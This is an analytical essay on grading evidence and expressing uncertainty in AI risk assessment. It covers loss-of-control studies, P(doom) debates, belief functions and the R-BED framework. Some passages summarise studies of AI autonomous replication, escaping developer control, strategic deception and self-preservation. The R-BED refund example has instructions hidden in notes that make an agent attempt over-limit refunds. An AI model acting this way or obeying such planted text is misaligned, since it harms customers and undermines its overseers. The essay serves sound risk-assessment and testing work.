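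The evidence for loss of control as a whole is graded "weakly plausible" because no property received a stronger positive grade. No combined estimate was calculated, since no validated model shows how the properties would work together. "Weakly plausible" means that there is evidence for the risk but that evidence has serious limitations. Many readers will probably take it to mean "unlikely", although it is not a probability. A label like "low-quality evidence in favour" would be clumsier but harder to misread.

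External validity was the most consistent weakness. Of the 25 pairs, 24 scored "proceed with caution" on it, one scored "insufficient", and none scored "reasonable". Some of this weakness may be permanent, because the most realistic test of whether a model can escape its developer's control would be to let it try on the open internet, which no responsible researcher would do. Uuk and colleagues therefore warn regulators against using one evidence threshold for every kind of risk, because loss of control may look less well supported than simpler risks even if the danger is comparable.

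The choice of studies also affects the verdicts. Uuk and colleagues selected them partly for their influence, and they accept that striking positive results attract more attention than null results. They argue that this makes their conclusion safer, because even a selection tilted towards positive findings produced nothing above "weakly plausible". This is a good argument about the quality of the evidence but a weaker one about its direction. Only one study supports goal misgeneralisation, so an equally good study with the opposite result would change the verdict to "speculative". Each of the two studies on self-preservation also counts towards two other properties, so the eight verdicts are not independent.

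### When the studies disagree

Autonomous replication is graded "speculative" because there is one usable study on each side. Pan and colleagues (2025) reported that AI systems had copied themselves without human help, while Black and colleagues (2025) tested tasks that a model would need for replication and found that current models fell short. Both studies scored "reasonable" for construct validity and "proceed with caution" on the other two criteria. Under the same rules, the grade would also be "speculative" if both studies had been too flawed to use.

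If the studies are flawed, somebody should run better ones, but if decent studies conflict, somebody should find out why. In this case the two teams tested different things, and neither tested the whole process, in which a model would have to acquire resources, avoid detection and keep its copies running. IPCC authors would rate the evidence and the agreement separately, so a reader could see that the problem was low agreement. A risk assessment with only four labels would mark whether current models can replicate on their own as "unknown", and the assessors would have to explain the conflict in the written reason.

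The verdict on situational awareness is the only one that changes direction depending on the scoring. The positive studies share a weakness, since a model that recognises a public test may have memorised it. Phuong and colleagues (2025) found that models failed tests of situational awareness, and theirs is the only one of the 19 studies to score "reasonable" on two kinds of validity. Without two weaker positive studies, the property would have been rated "highly implausible" because of this result.

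Stricter scoring makes this verdict stronger, probably because a strict rater downgrades the two positive studies to "speculative", so they no longer count against it. The property then becomes "highly implausible" without any new evidence against it. A reader who saw only the final grade might wrongly think the verdict had held up under a tougher test.

The "highly plausible" rating that strategic deception supposedly gets under more lenient scoring is also doubtful. One study found weak evidence against deception, which should block that rating under the published rules, and scoring the study more generously would only make it count more heavily against deception. Uuk and colleagues varied only how strict the raters were, and leave open how the results would change under different rules.

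All these verdicts concern AI models released by mid-2025, and the search for studies ended that August. Models had more than a year to improve before the paper came out in October 2026. This matters most for the negative findings, since a model's failure on a test of situational awareness in early 2025 is weak evidence about its successors. Uuk and colleagues call their results a baseline for monitoring and not a ceiling on the risk. An assessor who reuses one of these grades should also record the date of the models.

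### What an average hides

*AI Exposure and AI Resilience* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) combines several evidence grades into one number, as part of a framework for judging how well software companies can cope with AI. The framework scores evidence 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of five properties: directness (how closely the evidence relates to the question), timeliness, completeness, the independence of the sources, and their agreement. By default, the overall score is the plain average. An AI safety assessor could use the same arithmetic.

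In the paper's invented example, the evidence scores 1 for directness, timeliness and independence, and 0.5 for completeness and agreement. The average is 0.8, and anything from 0.75 upwards can count as high confidence. Evidence that came entirely from AI models nobody uses any more would also average 0.8 if it scored 0 for timeliness and 1 for everything else. The evidence in the paper's example needs more sources, while the outdated evidence needs new tests on current models. When the five properties have equal weights, evidence can score 0 for any one of them and still reach "high".

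Mandl and colleagues keep the five separate scores on record because equal scores can rest on different evidence. Elsewhere in the framework, they rate a company's ability to adapt to AI by starting from the lower of two core scores rather than their average, which could hide a serious weakness. They also set confidence at the lower of evidence quality and agreement between assessors.

If Mandl and colleagues also used the lowest score for the five evidence properties, the outdated evidence would get 0 and their own example 0.5. Flage and Aven's criteria work similarly, since one serious failure makes knowledge weak. So does the rule that a single "insufficient" makes a study speculative. The drawback is that evidence with one fatal flaw gets the same grade as evidence with five. It is therefore best to publish all the scores and use the lowest only when somebody needs a single grade. Mandl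 and colleagues have not yet tested their framework empirically, so nobody knows whether their high-confidence ratings hold up better than the others.

### Do the graders agree?

Grades are opinions too, and two careful people may grade the same study differently. Wilson and colleagues report no data on such disagreement, and the ratings in Mandl and colleagues' example are invented. But Uuk and colleagues published every individual rating. Their three raters all agreed on 45 of the 75 scores, split two to one on 29, and gave three different answers on one.

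Some of this agreement would happen by luck, so statisticians use a correction:

corrected agreement = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A result of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Uuk and colleagues report two versions. Fleiss' kappa is 0.24, which they describe as fair agreement, and Gwet's AC1 is 0.67, which they describe as substantial. Both use the same observed agreement, since a randomly chosen pair of raters gave the same score about 73% of the time. The results differ because 79% of all ratings were "proceed with caution", and with ratings that concentrated, chance agreement is estimated at about 64% under kappa but about 18% under AC1.

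Uuk and colleagues consider AC1 more suitable for ratings as lopsided as these. That may be right, but neither coefficient shows whether the raters agreed on the scores that matter most. A study's grade depends on where its scores depart from the default, "proceed with caution", and the raters agreed much less on those scores. They were unanimous on 43 of the 63 final scores of "proceed with caution" but on only two of the 12 others. The study by Phuong and colleagues received the strongest grade in the assessment, but both of its "reasonable" scores on situational awareness were decided by two votes to one. If one more rater had objected to either, the study's grade would have fallen to "weakly implausible".

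Even this agreement may be slightly inflated. Uuk and colleagues used AI models to list possible problems with each study, and the raters read those lists. The models did not assign scores, and the raters scored separately. But no strict rule required them to finish before seeing the lists, so part of their agreement could come from reading the same text. Mandl and colleagues would count assessments as independent only if they share no intermediate judgements. The IPCC's guidance addresses a related problem, in which groups converge on one view and become overconfident. It suggests that all members write down their own assessment before the discussion starts.

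Even so, grades are no worse than the alternative, because the probabilities experts give for events nobody has measured are also opinions. Published criteria and individual votes at least let a critic find the source of a disagreement. Someone who doubts the verdict on situational awareness can look at the two split votes and dispute those. A grade published without criteria or votes, such as a bare "medium confidence", doesn't allow this.

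### Numbers where possible, scenarios where not

An assessor who accepts both numbers and grades still has to decide when to stop giving numbers. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes an order of preference that the 2025 expert meeting in Oxford proposed. A *risk tier* is a category of expected harm with safeguards that a developer commits to in advance. The meeting proposed that developers assign tiers by numerical estimates of likelihood and severity where modelling is possible. Where the error bars would be unacceptably wide, developers should use scenarios, or, if scenarios don't work either, tests of what the model can do.

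The memo uses cybersecurity as its example of a risk that suits numbers, because the field is mature and has a baseline to compare against, minor attacks will probably appear before major ones, and systems for reporting incidents already exist. This may be too optimistic about the data, since the SaferAI team found the historical figures on attacks poor and inconsistent. Caputo and colleagues consider the severity of loss of control hard to estimate because the possible outcomes vary so much. They also think damage to fundamental rights or to the information environment is inherently difficult to quantify.

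For risks like these, experts would write a set of representative scenarios. The top tier would be a scenario that has fully come true, and the lower tiers would be partial signs of it. For autonomous replication, the top tier might be a model that copies itself to outside servers and keeps running there, and a lower tier might be a model that can complete some of the steps. A developer could place a model in a tier without claiming to know the probability of escape.

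Caputo and colleagues also suggest adding a safety buffer to each tier, so that a borderline system ends up in the more dangerous category. The buffer would increase with measurement error and be larger in the higher tiers. A poorly measured system would then face stricter safeguards, but the record would still show the original estimate and its uncertainty. The "very high risk" verdict on the report card combines the estimate and its uncertainty into a single rating.

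Murray and Wisakanto, who co-wrote the memo, have both published methods for putting numbers on AI risks, so the two views overlap more than they may seem to. The remaining dispute is over when to give up on a number. Participants at the meeting did not settle how wide error bars must be to count as unacceptable, and the memo calls for criteria on when to use each approach.

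## The case against a single probability where evidence is thin

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should now stop relying on numerical estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They object to the use of these estimates in public policy, not to forecasting in general or to companies using such forecasts in their own planning. In their view, a government that restricts the open release of AI models owes a justification to the people who would have used them, and an expert's "10%" does not provide one unless the expert can explain how they arrived at it.

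### What could justify a probability of extinction?

Most everyday risk figures come from past frequencies. An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers. The estimate depends on which drivers count as similar, but Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that it might vary by only 20% or so. Extinction caused by AI has no comparable set of past cases. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as comparisons. None of these helps much with the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

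A good theory can support a probability estimate for an event with no record. Scientists have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but they have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from those to the frequency of large ones. They use physics and some data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin harvests worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory for AI, where the outcome depends on technical progress and on how people govern the technology. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind these estimates far weaker than those in the asteroid model, and even with a correct estimate, we would not know whether people could control such an AI.

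Forecasters then have only their own judgement to rely on, and their judgements differ widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The middle half of the AI experts gave estimates from 0.25% to 12%. Participants had months and a financial incentive to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

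Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that forecasters' past records would help us decide whom to trust. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, reliably showing that this forecaster is worse would take around 100 million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and around a trillion under another. They conclude that nobody can detect a habit of exaggerating rare risks.

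This conclusion is too strong. In their example, the two forecasters answer different questions, and only one question in a hundred concerns an event with less than a 1% chance, so almost all of the scoring is irrelevant to the flaw. Someone who looked only at the forecasts of 1% would find it much sooner. If someone made 299 independent forecasts of 1% and none of the events happened, that would already point to exaggeration, just as 299 trials without a failure put a failure rate below 1%. Their better objection to track records is that a forecaster who is good at elections, or even at other kinds of rare events, may have no particular skill at predicting what AI will do.

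They also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. They set aside reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict people's freedom.

The July 2024 essay accepts that better evidence could in theory change its conclusion, which its authors still held a year later. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes the future they consider most likely without giving probabilities. Austin ML Journal Club's summary of that essay, also titled *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), reports that they still see no basis for AI risk probabilities that is comparable to the data behind insurance prices.

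### Chance and ignorance on one die

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) also thinks a single probability of AI catastrophe ("P(doom)" in slang) is a poor way to describe the risk. However, he wants to keep the analysis quantitative by assigning a separate number to ignorance.

His example is a six-sided die of which a player has seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. If the three unseen sides are all blank, the chance of rolling a star is 1/6, and if they all have stars, it is 4/6. An even guess, which gives each unseen side a 50% chance of a star, produces

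1/6 + 1/2 × 3/6 = 5/12, or about 42%.

Lohn gets a different single figure, 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star. Both 1/3 and 5/12 are reasonable estimates, but neither shows that the true chance could be as low as 17% or as high as 67%. Someone who had examined every side of a twelve-sided die and counted five stars would also report 5/12, but with much stronger evidence.

*Evidence theory*, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed, keeps the two situations apart. Denœux (2018), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, sets out the formulas. The assessor divides a total weight of 1, called *mass*, among sets of outcomes. Mass on a set with several outcomes means that the evidence points to the set but does not favour any outcome within it. For the die, this gives

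m({star}) = 1/6, m({no star}) = 2/6, m({star, no star}) = 3/6.

*Belief* in a result A is the mass of all sets that guarantee A. *Plausibility* is the mass of all sets that are compatible with A:

Bel(A) = sum of m(B) over every set B contained in A

Pl(A) = sum of m(B) over every set B that overlaps A = 1 − Bel(not A)

Belief in a star is therefore 1/6, and its plausibility is 1/6 + 3/6 = 4/6. Belief in "no star" is 2/6. The two beliefs add up to 3/6, and the other 3/6 is ignorance. Once the player has seen all six sides, no ignorance remains, and belief and plausibility both equal the ordinary probability.

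*Interval probability* starts from every probability that fits the evidence and reports the lowest and the highest:

lower probability of A = smallest P(A) that fits the evidence

upper probability of A = largest P(A) that fits the evidence

For the die, these are again 1/6 and 4/6, but the two theories have different rules for updating on new evidence. Wilson and colleagues use intervals to explain epistemic uncertainty. Instead of reporting a 40% chance that a model gives inaccurate information, an evaluator might report a chance between 25% and 50%.

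*Possibility theory* gives each outcome a score from 0 (impossible) to 1 (fully possible), and at least one outcome must score 1. It has two measures:

possibility of A = highest score of any outcome in A

necessity of A = 1 − possibility of "not A"

This works well for the question of how many sides have stars, since one, two, three and four are fully possible and other numbers are impossible. It works less well for the roll. The plausibilities of "star" and "no star" are 4/6 and 5/6, but one of them has to be raised to 1. Raising "no star" makes the range for a star 0 to 4/6, and the lower bound no longer reflects the star the player has seen. Raising "star" makes the range 1/6 to 1, and the upper bound no longer reflects the blanks.

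### Lohn's two extra questions

Of these methods, Lohn recommends belief and plausibility, partly because people already use the words. He wants policymakers to keep asking about the probability of an AI catastrophe, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not.

The recommendation is for risks where the uncertainty comes more from ignorance than from chance. Break-ins to computer networks are common enough to produce statistics, so Lohn thinks ordinary probability often works there. An unprecedented catastrophe has no such statistics. He mentions a study in which AI models advocated using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulations. That is a measured rate, but experts still do not know how real crises would develop or how far leaders would follow an AI's advice.

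An expert's answers form three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the catastrophe will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. For the die, they are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. These numbers can show what a disagreement is about. Lohn cites a study in which a group of sceptics put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1%, while a concerned group put it at 25%. He shows that both groups could have the same certainty of catastrophe, 0.0005. The sceptics would then have 0.4995 of certainty against it and 0.5 of ignorance, while the concerned group would have 0.0015 and 0.998. In that case, the groups would disagree only on the case against catastrophe. This is just one possible reading, because nobody asked the groups the extra questions.

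Lohn also has a formula for turning the three numbers back into a probability. He divides the certainty in catastrophe by the sum of the certainties for and against it, leaving out ignorance. For the die, this gives the 1/3 from the visible sides. But for an expert with 0.15 for catastrophe, nothing against it and 0.85 ignorance, the formula gives a probability of 100%, whereas splitting the ignorance evenly would give 57.5%. The formula is least reliable where evidence is thinnest, so it is safer to ask experts for the probability separately.

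Combining experts' judgments creates another problem. In one of Lohn's examples, two independent experts assign 15% and 20% belief to a catastrophe. If they assign the rest to ignorance, their combined belief is 32% and the plausibility is 100%. If they assign the rest to safety, the result depends on the rule used to combine them. Dempster's rule discards the combinations where the experts contradict each other and rescales the rest, which gives 4.2% for both belief and plausibility. Yager's rule counts the contradictions as ignorance, which gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%.

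Dempster's rule can also produce absurd results. In a well-known example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, another is 99% sure of concussion, and each gives a 1% chance of a brain tumour. A tumour is the only diagnosis that both allow, so the rule makes it certain. For this reason, *Resolving Zadehs Paradox* (2025) proposes possibility theory as a replacement.

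Lohn admits that the combination rules can give strange results, and that experts who estimate belief and plausibility are still trying to "quantify the unknowable". A deeper problem is that the player can count the unseen sides of a die, but nobody knows how many possible outcomes AI risk involves. Lohn suggests asking experts what fraction of the necessary information they have, but they could answer only if they knew what was missing, so an ignorance score of 0.998 looks more precise than it is. Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, treat ignorance as a separate category for situations like this, where nobody can give even a plausible range.

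### The decision still has to be made

The best reply to all these critics is that somebody has to decide anyway. Hickman (2024), who discloses that she worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, makes this argument against Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions on AI development because they think restrictions are likely to increase existential risk, and they recommend policies that suit "a range of possible estimates". Hickman asks how much the risk would increase and what the range is. She argues that people who refuse to give probabilities still rely on them, but in a form that nobody else can check.

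Hickman's own example shows how useful checking can be. A sceptic puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand already implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's figure. Hickman does not mention the inconsistency, but it helps her case, because nobody could have found it if the sceptic had only called the risk "negligible".

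However, putting a number on a risk does not guarantee that people will understand it. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her view as techno-optimistic because she put the chance of doom at only 15%.

The podcast Doom Debates gave a different reply in *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy* (2024), accusing Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability expresses a degree of belief, so even a unique event can have one. Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept this, but they deny that anyone's degree of belief about human extinction from AI is well enough supported to justify restricting other people.

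The earlier $10 million safeguard against a $1 billion attack is worth buying if the yearly chance of the attack is above 1%. A company doesn't need a single probability if its range is 2% to 10%, which justifies buying the safeguard, or 0.1% to 0.5%, which justifies going without it. But if the range is 0.1% to 10%, the expected yearly loss without the safeguard is anywhere between $1 million and $100 million, and the range does not show which option is better. A company that waits for better evidence before picking a number is still making a decision, because it will probably carry on without the safeguard by default.

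Taking the middle of the range does not solve this, because the middle depends on the scale. The ordinary midpoint is about 5%, and at that probability the safeguard is the better choice. Someone who thinks in orders of magnitude would choose 1%, where the two options cost the same.

### Rules for choosing with a range

Decision theorists have developed rules that use the whole range. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares several of them on a coin whose chance of landing heads is somewhere between 28% and 70%. The decision-maker can choose one of six bets:

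| Bet | Gain if heads | Gain if tails | Lowest expected gain | Highest expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 | 2.88 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 | 2.30 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 |

Choosing by expected value requires a single probability, but the evidence is consistent with probabilities that would make bet 1, 2 or 3 the best choice. Bet 2 is best if the chance of heads is below 40%, bet 3 if it is between 40% and about 67%, and bet 1 if it is higher.

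Someone guarding against the worst case would choose bet 5, which has the highest value in the "lowest expected gain" column. Either bet 2 or bet 3 has a higher expected gain at every probability, but bet 5 is appealing because its gain does not depend on the unknown chance.

More cautious rules remove only bets that are clearly worse. *Maximality* removes a bet if some other bet has a higher expected gain at every probability in the range, which leaves bets 1, 2, 3 and 5. *Interval dominance* removes a bet only if its highest expected gain is below another bet's lowest, which leaves every bet except bet 4. Troffaes notes that these lists get shorter as knowledge improves, while the worst-case rule usually picks a single option even in complete ignorance. A list of four acceptable bets accurately reflects the limited evidence, but the decision-maker still has to choose one.

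The rules can also disagree about which option is best. Denœux applies five of them to an investor choosing between stocks without knowing how likely each economic scenario is. The investor first discards a stock that never does better than one of the others. Each of the four remaining stocks comes first under at least one rule.

One of those rules treats every scenario as equally likely, like the even guess about the die, and Denœux shows how arbitrary this can be. He splits one scenario into two versions, with and without life on Mars. Nothing about the stocks has changed, but that scenario now counts twice and a different stock ranks first. The rule of minimising regret (the gap between what an option yields and what the best option would have yielded) is also flawed, because adding a new stock can reverse its ranking of two old ones, even if the new stock does not rank first.

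Denœux finds more support for a rule named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, which looks only at the best and worst results of each option:

score = α × worst result + (1 − α) × best result

Here α is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how pessimistic the decision-maker wants to be. With the 0.1% to 10% range, the company should buy the safeguard if α is more than 1/11. An α of exactly 1/11 is equivalent to treating the chance of an attack as 1%. The rule therefore still needs a judgement that has the same effect as choosing a probability. The advantage is that experts can report the range while the people accountable for the decision choose α.

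Much of the argument over AI policy is about which end of the range to use. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that are beneficial even if the risk is negligible. By that standard, the company would reject the safeguard unless it had other benefits. A reader commented on their essay that policies should also be beneficial if the risk is high. But when little is known, guarding only against the high end can justify heavy spending on almost no evidence that the harm will happen. One of Lohn's hypothetical experts has a belief in catastrophe of 0.001 and a plausibility of 0.997. If a company had those figures for the $1 billion attack, the worst-case rule would justify spending up to $997 million a year to prevent it.

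Philippe Smets, a researcher in evidence theory, proposed keeping belief and plausibility in the record and converting them to a single probability only when someone has to act. His method divides the mass on each set equally among its outcomes, which gives 5/12 for the die. Acting on probabilities protects the decision-maker from accepting a series of bets that loses money whatever happens. The equal shares still depend on how the assessor lists the outcomes, so the life-on-Mars problem remains. But anyone who questions the 5/12 can look up the recorded belief of 1/6 and plausibility of 4/6.

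If a range doesn't settle a decision, paying to narrow the range may also be worthwhile. The company would benefit from studying the attack if an inexpensive study could show whether the chance is above or below 1%. *AI as Normal Technology* similarly makes reducing uncertainty a main goal of AI policy.

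## Telling a gap from a question that does not apply

An assessor checking how much money an AI agent could lose may find its transaction limit left blank. The agent may have no limit, the team may have forgotten to record one, or the agent may be unable to make payments. Having no limit would be alarming only if the agent could make payments. The framework in *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* therefore allows four entries for this field: capped, uncapped, not applicable and unknown.

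Blanks cause trouble because a person or a program eventually has to interpret them, and the convenient interpretation is often the favourable one. An early version of that framework's software approved expanding a refund system whose first check supposedly stopped every unsafe payment, with no evidence that it did. It also approved a control that had caught none of 59 planted attempts, because the designer's assumptions overrode the result. An independent review found both errors, and the software now returns "insufficient" in the first case and "fail" in the second.

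### Two kinds of missing value

Edgar Codd, who devised the relational model behind most business databases, argued in *Missing Information (Applicable and Inapplicable) in Relational Databases* (1986) for two different marks where a database has no value. An *A-mark* means that a value is missing but applicable, such as the birth date of an employee who never gave one. An *I-mark* means that the property does not apply, such as the sales commission of an employee who sells nothing. Someone can replace the A-mark by finding out the birth date, but research can't replace the I-mark because there is no commission to find.

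SQL, the standard language for these databases, uses a single mark, NULL, for both cases. Its averaging function skips every NULL without a warning. If a company has tested seven of ten hazards and left the other three cells NULL, SQL returns the average failure rate of the seven. The result is the same whether the other three were irrelevant or nobody had tested them.

Statistical offices and central banks exchange data in a format called SDMX. Its standard codes distinguish a value that cannot exist from one that exists but nobody collected. FHIR, a standard for exchanging health records, makes finer distinctions. It has one code for a question that does not apply and separate codes for a question nobody asked, a question the patient could not answer, a question the patient declined to answer, a test nobody performed, and a value the sender is withholding.

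An AI risk assessor could use separate codes for different kinds of "unknown". A developer may never have tested for a hazard, may have run an inconclusive test, or may be keeping the result secret. An outside assessor would enter "unknown" in all three cases, but the first could call for a test, the second for a better test, and the third for a request to see the result.

The World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) has to classify substances even when the evidence is poor. It puts substances that fit no other category in Group 3, "not classifiable as to its carcinogenicity to humans". According to the preamble to IARC's reviews, a Group 3 classification is not a finding of safety and often reflects large gaps in research.

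Group 3 can also contain well-studied substances. Until 2019, IARC had a Group 4 for substances that probably do not cause cancer in humans, but only one, caprolactam, was ever in it. IARC then abolished the group and moved caprolactam to Group 3. Reviewers may add a sentence saying that a substance is well studied and shows no sign of causing cancer, but anyone who copies only the group number loses that information. An AI assessor who labels every test that found no failures "unknown" makes the same kind of mistake.

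### R-BED's four statuses

R-BED, which Srivastava published in November 2026, has separate entries for a gap and an inapplicable question. An assessor who uses it evaluates a *configured system*, i.e. a model together with its prompts, tools, permissions and safeguards. The assessor writes down claims about the system, such as "the server rejects refunds over the limit, whatever the model writes", and gives each claim one of four statuses:

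- *Supported (bounded)*: adequate evidence supports the claim, but only for the versions, population, conditions and period that it covers.
- *Refuted*: the evidence shows a violation.
- *Unresolved*: the evidence is missing, unreliable or too imprecise.
- *Not applicable*: a documented reason, which others can review, explains why the claim does not apply.

If the claim is about a rate, the team has to set the highest tolerable rate before the test. The result supports the claim only if its upper bound is at or below that rate.

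Srivastava illustrates this with an invented customer-service agent that can issue refunds. Testers hide instructions in notes that the agent reads, and 3 of 20 notes make it attempt a refund above its limit. This refutes the claim that a note cannot override the refund policy. The testers then force 25 over-limit attempts to see whether the payment system stops them. None goes through, but the upper bound on the failure rate is 13.7%, above the team's tolerance of 10%. Nobody has tested how quickly staff would notice a failure either, so the claim that the server rejects such refunds is unresolved. The team adds a separate check on the server, and reviewers from outside the team force 60 more attempts. Again none goes through, the upper bound falls to 6.0%, and the claim is now supported.

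The statuses resemble the four labels for observations, but they do not match exactly:

| R-BED status | Closest label | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Supported (bounded) | Quantified | A yes-or-no claim can be supported without a rate |
| Refuted | Quantified, or evidenced but unquantified | One violation refutes a prohibition, however rare violations are |
| Unresolved | Unknown | Includes rates that are measured too imprecisely for the tolerance |
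| Not applicable | Not applicable | No real difference, since both need a reason that others can check |

A status depends on what the team will tolerate, while a label depends only on the evidence. The 25 clean attempts give a quantified observation, "at most 13.7%", whatever tolerance the team has chosen. With a tolerance of 15%, the same attempts would have supported that part of the claim.

R-BED has no counterpart to "evidenced but unquantified". For example, one confirmed case of criminals using a particular model for fraud would refute the claim that this never happens, but the claim that it happens less than once in a million conversations would stay unresolved. A reader who saw only the unresolved claim would not learn that such fraud had been confirmed.

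Eight rules determine whether a team may deploy the system or must restrict it. Rule 4 forbids full deployment while any claim connected to a severe or irreversible harm is unresolved. Rule 8 requires the team to record the remaining risk as an upper bound or an explicit abstention, and never to treat it as zero without saying so. Insurance doesn't count as a reduction in harm, because it only changes who pays.

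In the refund example, the team still can't deploy the agent fully. The team prohibits any completed unauthorised refund and has no evidence from realistic operation that the agent complies. The rules allow a pilot on 5% of customer requests for 30 days. The pilot also depends on server checks that limit refunds and keep each customer's data separate, because restricting the agent to 5% of requests makes failures rarer but doesn't prevent them.

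R-BED also records who produced the evidence, on four levels. I0 is a self-assessment by the team that builds or operates the system, I1 is an assessment by a separate team with the same reporting line, I2 is by an independent department with its own reporting line, and I3 is by an outside party with no commercial stake in the result. If severe or irreversible harm is possible, I0 evidence alone is not enough. An independent team can still run a bad test, so Srivastava treats the level as a fact about the evidence, not as proof that the evidence is correct.

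R-BED is an unvalidated proposal by one author. Srivastava lists seven untested hypotheses about it, including that trained reviewers would agree on the statuses more often than by chance, and that independent testers would find failures that a team misses in its own work. Srivastava also warns that a record can satisfy every rule and still describe an unsafe system if the tests behind it were poor.

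### What a clean test shows

The earlier bounds for tests without failures (below 10% after 29 clean trials, 1% after 299 and 0.1% after 2,995) were for 95% confidence. For any confidence level c, setting the chance of n clean trials, (1 − p)ⁿ, equal to 1 − c gives the upper bound

p = 1 − (1 − c)^(1/n).

At 95% confidence, the bound is about 3/n for n clean trials, so a bound ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials. Higher confidence also takes more trials. For example, a bound of 1% needs 459 clean trials at 99% confidence.

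A test with no failures is evidence against a high failure rate, so it is not a gap. A system that failed one time in five would have only a 0.2% chance of passing all 29 trials in a test. But passing doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. A system that fails one time in a hundred would pass the same 29 trials about three times out of four, and would have a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 uses. Even after 2,995 trials without a failure, a service with a million uses a year could have nearly 1,000 failures a year without exceeding the upper bound on its failure rate.

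The record should state whether its 95% bound is one-sided or two-sided. The formula above gives a one-sided bound, which puts the whole 5% chance of error on the upper limit. A two-sided interval puts only 2.5% there, so its upper limit is higher. Srivastava says that 29 clean trials are enough for a tolerance of 10%, which is true of the one-sided bound. The refund example uses two-sided intervals, which give an upper limit of 11.9% after 29 clean trials, so a team would need 36 clean trials to support the same 10% tolerance.

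All these figures assume that the trials are independent. If testers try 299 rewordings of one request and the model treats them all alike, they learn roughly as much as they would from one trial, and one trial without a failure only puts the failure rate below 95%. The trials also have to resemble real use. The 60 forced-refund trials give an upper limit on the chance that this kind of attempt succeeds against this version of the system. They don't show how often customers or criminals would make such attempts, or whether someone could find another method that works.

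Waiting for unsafe actions to occur in ordinary traffic is slow. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* gives a calculation for a service in which 1% of actions are unsafe. A tester can plant 59 unsafe actions in an afternoon, but the service would have to process 7,211 actions for a 95% chance of containing 59 natural ones. Testers still need ordinary traffic to find out how often a control is needed, because planted actions only measure how well it works.

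The bound also fails if testers repeat the test until they get the result they want. Suppose the true failure rate is 10%. A single batch of 29 trials has a 4.7% chance of having no failures, but a team that runs 20 batches has about a 62% chance of getting at least one such batch. If the team reports only that batch, readers will believe the rate is below 10%. Testers who see a failure should report it and use a larger test. To show that a control stops at least 90% of unsafe actions, they need 29 trials if it misses none, 46 if it misses one and 61 if it misses two.

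### Checking applicability first

None of this arithmetic is needed if the question does not apply, which the assessor can usually tell from a description of the system. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*, also by Srivastava, includes the question of whether an AI tool improves staff decisions. This does not apply to a tool that speeds up refunds without changing who approves them. For a tool that handles payment disputes, nobody has recorded whether the question applies, so the entry is "unknown". A team that wants "not applicable" has to argue for it, because an empty field defaults to "unknown".

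The next check is whether the available evidence applies to the proposed use. The framework's test of expected losses returns one of eight status codes, of which one is a pass and two are failures. The other five mean "insufficient", but for different reasons: the inputs are missing, nobody has set a limit on acceptable loss, the evidence comes from a different scale of operation, someone has carried it over to a new scale without stating an adjustment, or the evidence is too weak. A team can use the specific code to decide what to do next, which it could not do with a bare "unknown".

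A synthetic case shows why the order of the checks matters. A refund system handles 300 cases a day in its pilot, and the company wants to expand it to 1,644. Staff can review 600 cases a day and are assumed to catch 85% of the unsafe refunds they see. In the pilot, they catch all 59 planted unsafe refunds. At the larger volume, they would see only about a third of the cases, and the expected loss would be $827,820 a year, above the $300,000 limit. If the only evidence comes from the pilot, the software returns "evidence not applicable" and the team extends the pilot. If the staff also catch all 59 at the larger volume, the software returns a failure and the team has to redesign the system.

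Checking the evidence first prevents a good pilot result from being taken as proof about a much larger operation. In this case, though, it also delays the obvious conclusion that the plan can't work. The company would need to stop about 75% of unsafe refunds to stay within its limit, and reviewers who see a random 36% of cases can't do that even if they never make a mistake, so more evidence about them wouldn't change the conclusion. It would be better to check first whether the question applies, then whether the plan fails on its own figures, and only then whether the evidence is good enough.

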